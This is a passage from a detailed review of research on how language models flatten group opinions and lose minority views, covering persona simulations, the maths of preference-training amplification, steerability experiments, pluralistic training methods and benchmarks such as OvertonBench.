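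### A hundred answers with too little disagreement

*Flattening* means portraying a group as more uniform in its views than it is, and it is a separate error from misportrayal. A model could sound exactly like a typical member and still leave out everyone else. To measure it, Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model for each identity and question, and compared their variety with that of the members' answers. They used four measures, including the number of points on a five-point scale that the answers covered. (For the political questions, this scale ran from conservative to liberal.)

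All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and for nearly every identity and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially uniform, and their 100 answers usually covered only about three of the five points. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. The human answers were less predictable. One participant used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who counts as non-binary. A model that omits such disputes leaves out the group's dissenters, even if everything it writes is true of many members.

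Wang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to replace a label such as "a Black man" with a name more common in that group, such as Darnell Pierre. This often brought answers closer to those of Black men and women, though not in every model, and it helped less for White people. It also cannot be used for blind or non-binary people, two of the groups that the models misportrayed most, because a name does not indicate either trait.

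The second was to raise the temperature, which makes less likely words more common. At a temperature of 1.2, GPT-4's answers were still less varied than people's. At 1.4, it used more unusual words than people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning.

### Is the prediction loss to blame?

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the training loss. They argue that it rewards more likely text and so discourages a wide range of answers, and they expect newer models trained the same way to have the same fault.

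The 90/10 calculation counts against this explanation, because the expected loss is lowest when a model reproduces the writers' real split. Training on this loss therefore discourages flattening as long as the text contains the disagreement and identifies who is speaking.

Wang and colleagues also point out that text seldom identifies its author, which explains more than their other point. Suppose 1,000 passages describe a blind person's view of immigration. Sighted people wrote 800 of them, and 95% of those connect the view with blindness. Blind people wrote the other 200, and only half of those make the connection. Even a model that learned this text perfectly would make the connection 86% of the time, because (760 + 100)/1,000 = 0.86. It would misrepresent blind people and hide how evenly they are split.

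This mixture would always pull a model towards what outsiders write, but it would flatten a group only if outsiders are more uniform than members. If outsiders disagreed among themselves more than members do, it would make the model's answers too varied. Wang and colleagues' data could help to settle whether outsiders are more uniform, since half of their participants were outsiders.

The instruction may also contribute. Writers rarely mention that a speaker is blind unless it matters to what follows, so a model given a prompt that mentions blindness is likely to write a continuation in which it matters. Names may have helped because writers usually name a speaker without signaling a topic.

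Decoding, the way a program picks words from the model's probabilities, cannot explain much of the flattening in these experiments. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used a temperature of 1, which leaves those probabilities unchanged.

Later training is a stronger candidate for the cause of flattening, because none of the four models Wang and colleagues tested was a base model. They chose one of the four, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, because its developer had removed moralising answers from its training examples. Its answers were flat too, which suggests that flattening can arise even when a model isn't trained to be cautious. But the developer had still trained it on example answers, so the result does not show that next-word prediction causes flattening.

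Liu and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, because six of their seven models started from the same base models, Llama 2. Averaging the small and large versions gives:

| Later training | Variety of statements | Gap on political personas |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.53 | 18 points |
| Also DPO | 0.45 | 17 points |
| RLHF | 0.38 | 15 points |

The models with preference training (RLHF) wrote less varied statements than the others, but they were no worse at portraying political personas whose views were unusual for their group. The loss of variety and the failure to set a group label aside may therefore have different causes. Preference training probably accounts for some of the loss of variety, but models that had only imitated example answers already failed to set the label aside. The RLHF models also had different training data from the others, so the comparison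 is suggestive at best.

A better test would give Wang and colleagues' questions to a base model and several tuned versions of it. Existing results from multiple-choice polls cannot replace this test, because base models spread their answers nearly evenly across the options and the question hardly affected them.

### Describing a person in more detail

If a group label leads a model to express the group's usual opinions, a fuller description of the person might lead it to express that person's own. Liu and colleagues found that statements generated for personas who disagreed with their group exaggerated the group's features less than statements for personas who agreed with it, by 0.114 to 0.146 on their measure. But the statements for dissenting personas were also slightly less varied.

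Wang and colleagues compared demographic labels with other ways of getting a range of answers, including star signs, personality types and short descriptions of imaginary people, such as one who had a cat called George and liked chicken and rice. The descriptions of imaginary people produced the widest range in three of the four models, partly because the answers repeated details from them. A range of answers is useful for brainstorming, but it does not show that any real person would give them.

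Interviews can describe real people in far more individual detail than a label can. Harry and Feng describe a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model's predictions matched the participants' answers to the General Social Survey 83% as often as the participants matched their own answers when asked again. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the model would predict about 66% correctly. But the 83% figure is an average over all answers, so it does not show how often the model was right when people disagreed with their own group.

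Harry and Feng doubt that more detail can solve the problem. Real people behave differently as parents, employees or friends, they argue, while a persona treats identity as a fixed attribute. They divide a person's response to a situation into what people of that type would do and a remainder specific to the person. Their proof shows that a simulation with a fixed persona cannot track this remainder, however large the model or long the description. It needs two assumptions:

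- Beyond the person's type and demographic details, the persona contains no information about the remainder.
- The situations in which the person appears contain no such information either.

The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and a detailed description can easily break the first assumption. Suppose an official objects to bribery when he is at home but stays silent about it at work. A fixed text can describe this difference, and a model given that text can portray him correctly in both places. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's behaviour in several situations would break the assumption. Their proof therefore applies best to short demographic profiles, and less clearly to a two-hour interview.

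They also calculate what happens if a little information leaks. The covariance between the simulated remainder and the real one, a measure of how far the two vary together, is then at most

4*M*² √((ε₁ + ε₂)/2),

where *M* is the largest possible size of a remainder, and ε₁ and ε₂ are the amounts of information that leak through the persona and the situation. This limit soon stops ruling anything out. The covariance can never exceed *M*², and the formula reaches that value when the leaks total 0.125 nats. A persona that reveals whether someone belongs to the 10% who would object in a given situation leaks 0.325 nats.

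Harry and Feng propose a design that first selects an identity to suit the situation, such as parent or employee, and then has the model act it out. They tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three different forums. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real users' personality scores. In the simulations, the share was 91% with fixed personas and 29% with the new design, which is still far too high. None of the designs tracked what was specific to each person. On that measure, the correlation with the real users was 0.026 for fixed personas and 0.004 for the new design.

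Their second test used a published survey in which 829 Black Americans rated advertisements for a clinical trial. Both people who trusted the healthcare system and people who distrusted it responded less favourably to an advertisement about blood pressure than people in between. Harry and Feng compared the directions of six such effects with those in their simulations. The fixed personas matched five of the six and the new design matched two, while guessing would match three on average. But the fixed personas matched none after the researchers added one sentence to their prompt that neutrally mentioned the advertisement's theme. Their initial success therefore probably came more from the wording of the prompt than from anything the model had captured about trust.

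## What preference training does to minority views

Language models portray groups as more uniform than they are, probably in part because of preference training. A short calculation shows that training a model on raters' choices can make it give the majority's answer almost every time, even when the majority among the raters is modest.

### From raters' choices to a model's odds

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result for RLHF and DPO, which have the same optimum. Take a prompt with two possible answers, "eating meat is acceptable" (A) and "eating meat is wrong" (B). RLHF then has three steps:

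1. Show both answers to raters and record which one each prefers. A share *p* of them prefers A.
2. Fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into choices, a rater prefers A with probability *e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (*e*<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + *e*<sup>*r*(B)</sup>).
3. Train the language model to maximise its average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. The number β sets how heavily the training penalises departures from the base model.

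Step 2 uses the same logarithmic loss as next-word prediction, so the best-fitting scores reproduce the raters' split exactly. This requires

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)].

For an 80/20 split, the gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39.

In step 3, let *q* be the probability that the trained model gives A, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the probability that the base model gave it. The training maximises

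*q r*(A) + (1 − *q*) *r*(B) − β [*q* ln(*q*/*q*<sub>0</sub>) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>))].

The slope of this expression is zero when the gap between the scores equals β times the change in the logarithm of the odds. Substituting the gap from step 2 gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = *q*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>) × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]<sup>1/β</sup>.

The new odds are therefore the base model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the exponent is 10. The table shows how often the trained model gives A if the base model gave A and B equally often.

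| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. When β is 0.1, a view that one rater in five prefers appears in about one in a million answers.

The reward model still contains the raters' exact split, and the minority view disappears only when training maximises the reward. A always gets a higher reward than B, so without the penalty the best policy would be to answer A every time. Only the penalty keeps B in use, and it is weak at β = 0.1.

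At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split, but only because the base model in this example had no preference. If the base model already answered 90/10 in favor of A and the raters also split 90/10, the odds of A would be 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or a 98.8% probability. The majority would count twice, once through the training text and once through the raters.

A base model's lean towards the minority view survives preference training only if the raters are nearly evenly divided. If the base model gave B 99% of the time and 55% of raters preferred A, training at β = 0.1 would raise A from 1% to 7%. If 80% of raters preferred A, A would rise to 99.99%.

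### Three assumptions behind the numbers

Real training may stop well before reaching the optimum the formula describes, because developers train for a limited number of steps. The reward model also fits the ratings imperfectly.

It also assumes one pooled reward, which records how many raters preferred each answer but not who they were. Suppose 80 of 100 raters eat meat and prefer A, while the other 20 are vegetarians and prefer B. Pooling gives an 80/20 split, and the trained model almost never gives B. But if some prompts said the user was a vegetarian, and raters preferred answers that suited the user, most raters would choose B for those prompts. The same exponent would then make B nearly certain there. Preference training could remove a view from a model's default answers and strengthen it in answers to people who ask for it, depending on which prompts the raters see.

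The last assumption is that raters disagree because they hold different views, but some disagreement comes from carelessness. If everyone thought A was better but one rater in five clicked the wrong button, the ratings would also split 80/20, and a model that always answered A would be correct. In such cases, the amplification removes errors, as a majority vote would. In one of the datasets that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and researchers attribute much of that to noise. Careless raters and dissenters have the same effect in the formula, so developers would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether the same person gives the same answer when asked again.

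### Base models and their tuned versions

If the argument is right, tuned models should match the spread of human opinion less well than their base models do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Position*, a roadmap for models that serve people with different values. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from international opinion polls and the other from a personality questionnaire. They compared answers using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. On this measure, Japanese and American poll answers are 0.26 apart.

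| Model | Distance from Americans' opinions: base → tuned | Distance from people's personality answers: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (tuned as Tulu) | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

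Tuning increased the distance in every case except GPT-3's personality answers. That exception is weak evidence, because OpenAI no longer offers the original models and Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that one of the two models they compared was a tuned version of the other. The tuned models' answers were also less spread out.

These comparisons establish that variety falls, but they are weaker evidence of what the models have learned. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that a base model can come fairly close to matching a divided public's answers just by spreading its probability almost evenly across the options. A tuned model can do worse because it has begun to respond to the questions and gives one answer to each. Developers had also trained some of the tuned models on example answers, so preference training is not the only difference between those models and their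 base versions.

### When one answer contains several

A tuned model's answers may resemble one another because each one covers more viewpoints. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the base and chat versions of the smallest Llama 2 model on 434 contested questions. They sampled five answers to each question and used GPT-4 to sort them into "yes", "no", "both" and "other".

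The base model usually argued for one side, in 37 words on average, while the chat model usually presented both, in 412. A single answer from the chat model therefore tended to cover more views, even though its five answers to a question were more alike than the base model's. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move towards *Overton pluralism*, Sorensen and colleagues' term for setting out the range of reasonable views in a single answer.

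The amplification formula can produce the same result. Slocum and colleagues extend it to more than two answers by replacing *p* with the share of raters who like an answer best. Suppose 30% of raters like the case for A best, 25% like the case for B best, and 45% prefer an answer that gives both. If the base model gave the three answers equally often, the trained model would present both sides 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Its answers would vary much less from one to the next, but nearly all of them would include the minority view.

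Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had discarded anything useful. On 50 open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how much of its content also appeared in the chat model's answer. Base answers with content that the chat answer lacked were usually unhelpful.

This is a fair objection to treating every loss of variety as a loss of views, but the test could miss some minority views. GPT-4 has itself gone through preference training, so it might rate a blunt statement of an unpopular position as unhelpful. An answer labelled "both" also covers only two positions, so on whether eating meat is wrong, it could leave out someone who objects to factory farms but not to hunting. And not every current model gives both sides, since most of GPT-5.5's answers in the *Washington Post*'s test gave only one.

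Lake and colleagues then prompted base models to imitate tuned ones. Given a few example answers and some hints about content, the base models wrote answers that were as similar to a tuned model's answers as that model's answers were to each other. They conclude that tuning selects from what a base model can already do and adds little. But their result does not show that a tuned model can still write everything its base model could.

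### Training a model on one side

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) set out to run that reverse test. They distinguish *default collapse*, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one view, from a loss of steerability, in which the model can no longer express another view when told to. A model could show default collapse and still be steerable.

The researchers trained the models themselves so that they knew exactly what the training had favoured. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that express opposite values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which contrasts a preference for predictability with tolerance of uncertainty. The questions covered six such pairs of values, including individual autonomy versus loyalty to the group. For each pair, the researchers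 trained one copy of a model towards each side, making twelve runs, and they kept all the questions about work and family out of the training.

The starkest results came from Llama-3.1 after it had learned to imitate answers from one side:

- Before training, it followed instructions to answer from either side on 88% of new questions. Afterwards it did so on 0.9%.
- Without instructions, it gave the trained side's answer to practically every question.
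- The results were almost the same on work and family, so the training had changed how the model applied a general value and not only its answers on familiar topics.

A model answering at random would follow both instructions on 25% of questions. This model did so on 0.9%, which means it was choosing the trained side regardless of which side it had been told to take.

Besides training on example answers, Dierking and colleagues tested preference training by using DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, with every preference in the data favouring the same side. The model's default collapsed almost completely at every β they tried. The formula predicts this, because unanimous raters have infinite odds, which stay infinite whatever the exponent. Steerability depended much more on β. By the end of training, the model could still be steered to either side on over 80% of questions at β = 2, but on fewer than 25%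 at β = 0.05. These figures use β as defined above, which is the inverse of the value the paper reports.

Training on neutral prompts, which did not tell the model to take a side, also changed what the model did when a prompt named one. The formula does not predict this second result because it treats each prompt separately. Preference training can therefore weaken a view even when someone asks for it, unless the training includes such requests.

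### How much disagreement the raters need

Dierking and colleagues also tested what happens when the ratings conflict. They trained Llama-3.1 with RLHF, using reward models fitted to preferences that favoured one side on all the training questions, on 75% of them, or on 55%. With the weakest penalty (β = 0.001), the language model's default favoured the trained side on this share of new questions:

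| Split in the ratings | Trained side favoured by default |
|---|---|
| 100/0 | 92% |
| 75/25 | 93% |
| 55/45 | 70% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the ratings favored the minority side, but they made no difference. The reward model learned to score the majority side higher on nearly every question, including most of those where the rating had favored the minority side.

At an ordinary β of 0.1, the effect was much smaller than the formula implies. With unanimous ratings, the default favoured the trained side on only 57% of questions. The reward models' scores explain much of this. A 55/45 split should produce a gap of 0.20 between the two answers' scores, but the typical gap was 0.01 or less. At this β, a gap of 0.01 would raise the majority's answer from 50% to about 52.5%, while a gap of 0.20 would raise it to 88%. The reward models had trained for only six or seven steps, far short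 of the optimum that the derivation assumes. The calculation shows which way preference training pushes and how far it could go, but it doesn't show how far the training of a particular commercial model went.

The measurements after RLHF are also less reliable than those after DPO or imitation. Many of the RLHF models put less than 40% of their probability on the answer letters "A" and "B" combined, so the researchers were comparing two small numbers. They trained each version only once, so the figures do not show how much the results would vary by chance.

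The effect was smaller on real political disagreements. Dierking and colleagues repeated the imitation experiment with Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans give opposite answers. Llama-3.1 was already poor at this task, so its score had less room to fall. It followed both sides on 46% of new questions before training and on 31% afterwards.

### Deleted or only made unlikely?

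A view that a model no longer expresses might be gone from its weights, or the model might still be able to produce it under the right conditions. The two possibilities predict different results:

- If training only made the view unlikely, a suitable prompt should often bring it back. A little retraining should restore it, including on topics that the retraining never mentions.
- If training deleted the view, no prompt should recover it, and the model should need about as many examples as it would take to learn the view for the first time.

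Under the formula, B becomes unlikely but keeps some probability as long as some raters prefer it and β is above zero. In principle, a user could undo the amplification by raising the sampling temperature. If raters split 80/20 and β is 0.1, sampling a one-word answer at a temperature of 10 would return the original 80/20. But this fails for longer texts, because a high temperature also makes badly chosen words more likely. In the examples from Slocum and colleagues, a model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 drifted into fragments of computer code while discussing class and nationality.

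Dierking and colleagues' experiments mostly support the same conclusion. The researchers asked the one-sided versions of Llama-3.1 to answer in their own words, and an AI judge rated how fully each answer followed its instruction. A score of 7 means the answer followed it completely, 4 means the answer took neither side, and scores below 4 mean it argued for the opposite side.

| Stage of one-sided training | Multiple choice: follows both sides | Written answers: follows the untrained side |
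|---|---|---|
| Before | 88% | 6.28 |
| After 48 updates | 27% | 5.94 |
| After 1,314 updates | 0.7% | 4.89 |
| End | 0.9% | 5.12 |

After 1,314 updates, the models almost never chose the untrained side's option on request, but they still leaned towards it on average when they wrote a few sentences. Anyone using only the multiple-choice test would have concluded that the view was gone. Its expression had clearly weakened, though, and might have weakened more with further training.

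The researchers then investigated why the models failed to follow instructions. They described one side's values and asked which of two answers matched them, without asking the model to adopt those values. Llama-3.1 identified the right answer for both sides on 76% of questions before the one-sided training, but only 11% afterwards. It therefore failed to identify the other side's answer more often than it identified the answer and declined to give it.

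Retraining on this recognition task alone brought recognition back to 94% and multiple-choice steerability to 95%. The models could also identify and follow both sides on work and family, which the retraining had not covered. By default, they still took the trained side on 90% of questions. In written answers, they followed instructions slightly better than before any training, averaging 6.63, although 13% of the answers were unusable.

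We would expect quick recovery on untouched topics if the view had become hard to reach but had not disappeared. But the recognition questions used wording close to that of the steering instructions, so the models may partly have learned to respond to instructions of that kind. Dierking and colleagues also did not compare these models with one that had never learned the values. If such a model learned them equally fast from the same examples, the recovery would not be evidence of what the first model had kept.

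On the Pew questions, one-sided training reduced steerability from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. A failure to recognise the other side's answer therefore cannot fully explain the drop in steerability, though retraining on recognition still raised steerability to 66%.

Current commercial models also seem to retain the ability to express views that they do not express by default, since Bućan and colleagues elicited opposing political positions from the seven they tested by describing the beliefs in the prompt. Developers train these models on many kinds of prompts, including requests to play a role, and this training may prevent the losses that Dierking and colleagues found in their experiment.

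All of this evidence concerns broad outlooks. Autonomy, group loyalty and socialism appear throughout the training text, so a model has many ways to recover them. But the name of a small sect's founder, or the sect's reason for refusing to swear oaths, may appear in only a few documents. Further training could erase such details while leaving the general outlook intact, and none of these experiments would detect the loss.

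Whether preference training removes a minority view from the weights or only makes it rare in answers matters less to most users than to researchers. If only one in a million answers to a neutral question contains the view, someone who asks that question is very unlikely to see it. The distinction does matter to users who already know the view exists, because they can ask for it by name.

### Training that keeps more than one view

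The divergence penalty in RLHF does two jobs. It rewards varied answers, and it rewards answers that the base model would consider likely. Because a single β controls both, a developer who wants more variety also has to keep the model closer to the base model. Slocum and colleagues separate the two in *Soft Preference Learning*, which maximises

average reward + α × (entropy of the answers) − β × (cross-entropy with the base model).

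Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely they are under the base model. The optimal odds become

[*q*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>β/α</sup> × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]<sup>1/α</sup>.

If α equals β, this is ordinary RLHF. Raising α reduces the exponent on the raters' odds, and at α = 1 the model reproduces their split, apart from a small pull from the base model. With β = 0.1 and a base model that has no preference, the majority's answer appears this often:

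| Raters who prefer A | α = 0.1 (RLHF) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 73% | 60% | 55% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 99.9% | 94% | 80% |

Slocum and colleagues trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, with Soft Preference Learning and with DPO, then compared them on nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising DPO's temperature on all nine. On six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried. On the 60 statements of the Political Compass, doubling α increased the spread of opinions about as much as raising DPO's temperature to 1.4, and the text stayed readable.

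The gains came with some loss of reliability. On hard school mathematics problems, a version with α only 10% above β solved 58% within 128 attempts, compared with 49% for DPO. But on problems of medium difficulty, its first attempt succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 9.0% for DPO. Quality also fell at high values of α, and the method worked best somewhere between ordinary RLHF and a full reproduction of the raters' split, which limits how much it can help small minorities. If 20% of raters prefer a view, doubling α raises its frequency from one answer in a million to one in a thousand, so most users still would not see it.

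Varied opinions can also rest on poor evidence. One of the new model's answers argued that class divides people more than nationality does, a position the DPO model had rejected. It supported this with a quotation and page number attributed to the anticolonial writer Frantz Fanon. Slocum and colleagues do not report checking whether the quotation was genuine.

Other methods keep different views separate during training. In Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), described in Dierking and colleagues' review of earlier work, a model first draws a belief and then writes an answer that fits it. Training matches the frequency of each belief to a target and applies DPO with the belief as part of the context. The case for vegetarianism can therefore be the preferred answer when the model has drawn a vegetarian's belief, even if most raters eat meat. However, the method needs training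 data labeled with beliefs, and GDPO's developers acknowledge that many real datasets lack such labels.

Pairwise calibrated rewards, a method from Daniel Halpern and colleagues (2025), use several reward functions instead of pooling the raters into one score. For each pair of answers, the share of functions that score an answer higher must match the share of raters who prefer it. If raters split 80/20 between A and B, four of five functions would score A higher and one would score B higher. A developer could train one model on each function and pick one of the five at random for each user, so about one user in five would get an answer from the minority's model. But matching the shares separately for each pair does not guarantee that each model is coherent. The function that scores the vegetarian's preferred answer higher on meat might score the majority's preferred answer higher on leather.

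Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer choose the mix of views directly. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to RLHF for departing from a target mix, such as half the answers on each side. Suppose the target is 50/50 and the reward gap is 1.39, as it would be for an 80/20 split of raters. As β approaches zero, the minority view's share falls to zero under ordinary RLHF but settles at 20% with the second penalty at full weight. The method also leaves the relative frequency of answers within each view unchanged, so in theory the minority view keeps its best-rated statements.

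In two small trials, Dierking and colleagues rewarded one value and set a target mix of views for another. The rewarded value rose as intended, from 43% to 97% of default answers in one trial and from 82% to 91% in the other. Divergence from the target mix fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. But the training matches the mix across all relevant questions together. A model could therefore meet the target by defending hierarchy on every question about schools and equality on every question about offices, without giving both views on any single question.

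These methods change how often a model produces a view without being asked for it. Spectrum Tuning (2025), from Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, also aims to make models steerable. It trains a model on tasks such as imitating one person's answers after seeing a few of them, which rewards the model for using what the context reveals about the speaker. Dierking and colleagues report that its developers also found released instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base versions across a broad range of tasks. If a model trained this way can infer a dissenter's fourth opinion from three she supplies, it might be more useful to her than a model that produces her view unasked for one user in five.

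## Minority views in answers, summaries and simulated discussions

A model that can express a minority view on request may still leave it out when it also has to represent the majority view in the same text. This can happen when the model answers a contested question, summarises what many people have said, or plays every participant in a discussion.

An answer about meat *mentions* the vegetarian view if it says that some people object to killing animals, but to *state* the view, it has to give an account that vegetarians would recognise. In a simulated discussion, a model also has to *defend* the view by arguing for it over several turns and giving it up only when someone offers a good reason.

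### How many viewpoints an answer covers

An answer achieves Overton pluralism if it covers all the reasonable views on a question, known together as the question's *Overton window*. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A view that only a tiny sect accepts therefore has to meet the first condition.

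Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this definition into a test called OvertonBench. It has 60 questions, 15 about politics and 45 about subjects such as work, religion and family. The researchers recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant took three questions and did the following for each:

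1. Write a short answer giving your own view.
2. Read answers from eight models and rate how far each represents your perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. Vote on at least ten other participants' answers (agree, disagree or neutral).

An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating is at least 4. The score for a question is

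coverage = (viewpoints covered) / (all viewpoints found),

and a model's overall score is the average across questions. A second, weighted score counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people in the group. On gun control, for example, the algorithm found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, on the first measure and 0.66 on the second.

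The table shows some of the results, adjusted for differences between questions, along with two reference points.

| | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B (lowest) | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| All eight models' answers together | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| An answer that satisfied only the largest group | 0.17 | 0.52 |

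None of the eight answers satisfactorily stated about three in ten of the viewpoints. On the weighted measure, seven of the eight models scored lower than an answer that satisfied only the largest group, so they often failed to satisfy that group too. Larger groups gave only slightly higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.25 between a group's size and its average rating.

The way the test forms groups may explain part of this. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could put one person in a group alone. On the death penalty it found nine viewpoints, and DeepSeek R1 covered four of them, but those four groups contained only four people in total, or 6.6% of the participants. A group counts as covered when its average rating reaches 4, so one person's rating is enough to cover a group of one. The unweighted score therefore depends heavily on individuals whose views may not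 be common enough to belong in the Overton window. On climate policy, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini each covered one viewpoint in four, but the group R1 covered contained 5% of the participants and the group o4-mini covered contained 80%.

The rating question may also make a perfect score impossible, because it asks whether the whole response represents the participant's perspective. If an answer explained six opposed views equally well, a vegetarian would find hers in only one paragraph of six and might reasonably give the answer a 3. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) raises a similar objection to the automated test, in which a model predicts people's ratings, because the prompt often favours a response that takes one side over one that presents several. The paper therefore rewords the prompt to ask whether a response includes the person's perspective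 among others. The original wording comes closer to testing whether a model has stated a view, while a model could do well on the new one by giving each view a sentence.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the automated version of their measure to score three models from the second half of 2025 on the 15 political questions. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of the eleven models. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, nearly always gave both sides in the *Washington Post*'s test. Gemini's balanced answers may mention both sides without satisfying people on either, or the automated judge may undervalue balance. The judge also overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these questions, giving it 0.33 when people's own ratings gave it 0.23.

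Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage with an earlier measure of political slant. Models with more slanted answers tended to cover more viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality), and they suggest there may be a trade-off between coverage and neutrality. However, the comparison included only seven models, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong more than a third of the time.

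An answer can also score high on coverage while including invented views, which a reader who doesn't know the subject could not tell from real ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes also reporting *validity*, the share of the views in an answer that people support. If people hold six views on a question and an answer lists five of them plus five invented ones, its coverage is 5/6 but its validity is 1/2.

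### Every topic but few points of view

A model can mention every point people make about a subject without representing any one person's overall view of it. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, tested this with reviews of 100 books from the website Goodreads. They split human reviews into sentences and grouped those with similar meanings, such as complaints about a slow plot, into *aspects*. They then sorted whole reviews into five clusters, called *perspectives*, according to the aspects each review contained.

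Next, they had models review the same books, first with a plain prompt and then with a different persona for each review. A model counted as covering an aspect or perspective if at least one of its reviews fell into it.

| Model | Aspects: plain → personas | Perspectives: plain → personas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4% → 65.5% | 35.9% → 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% → 92.2% | 31.7% → 38.4% |
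| Gemini 2.5 (a small version) | 71.8% → 97.9% | 28.5% → 33.8% |

Human reviews that the researchers had kept out of the clustering covered 97.6% of the perspectives. With personas, Gemini touched on nearly every aspect, but its reviews of a typical book still fell into fewer than two of the five perspectives. Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped these three models less than personas did, but it helped the two versions of OLMo 2, another small model, more than personas did. Neither version covered much more than half of the perspectives.

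The ratings show the same loss of variety. GPT-4.1 mini's personas gave the books 3.48 stars on average, close to the human average of 3.52. But the personas seldom loved or hated a book, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.30 for the human ratings.

The perspective results may exaggerate the gap. The method counts how many sentences of each kind a review contains, so its five clusters may partly separate long reviews from short ones. A model that always writes reviews of similar length would then appear to have few perspectives. Book reviews also differ from moral disagreements, and all the models tested are small or old. But the distinction between aspects and perspectives applies to dissent. A set of answers about eating meat could mention cruelty, health, religion and the climate many times without ever combining them as a Jain or an environmentalist would.

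### Minority opinions in summaries

When a model summarises people's opinions, it only has to keep the minority views they have already written down, whereas in an answer it has to supply those views itself. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keep minority views in summaries. For this test, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI has changed people's lives. The models summarised the opinions, and the researchers used a small model they had trained on human ratings to score how well each summary represented each opinion.

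They identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States, and counted those who said yes as minorities. Second, they used an algorithm that converts each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and finds the opinions furthest from their neighbours. On tariffs, they ran the algorithm separately on supporters, opponents and neutral participants, and picked the most unusual tenth of each group.

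The table shows how much lower the summaries scored for minority opinions than for the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Opinions that the algorithm found unusual | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The first kind of minority scored lower with every model, and the second kind with most models. Under the researchers' scale conversion, a gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale, and a gap of 0.02 to less than 0.2. When the researchers picked opinions at random as a check, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of the minority groups does not explain the results.

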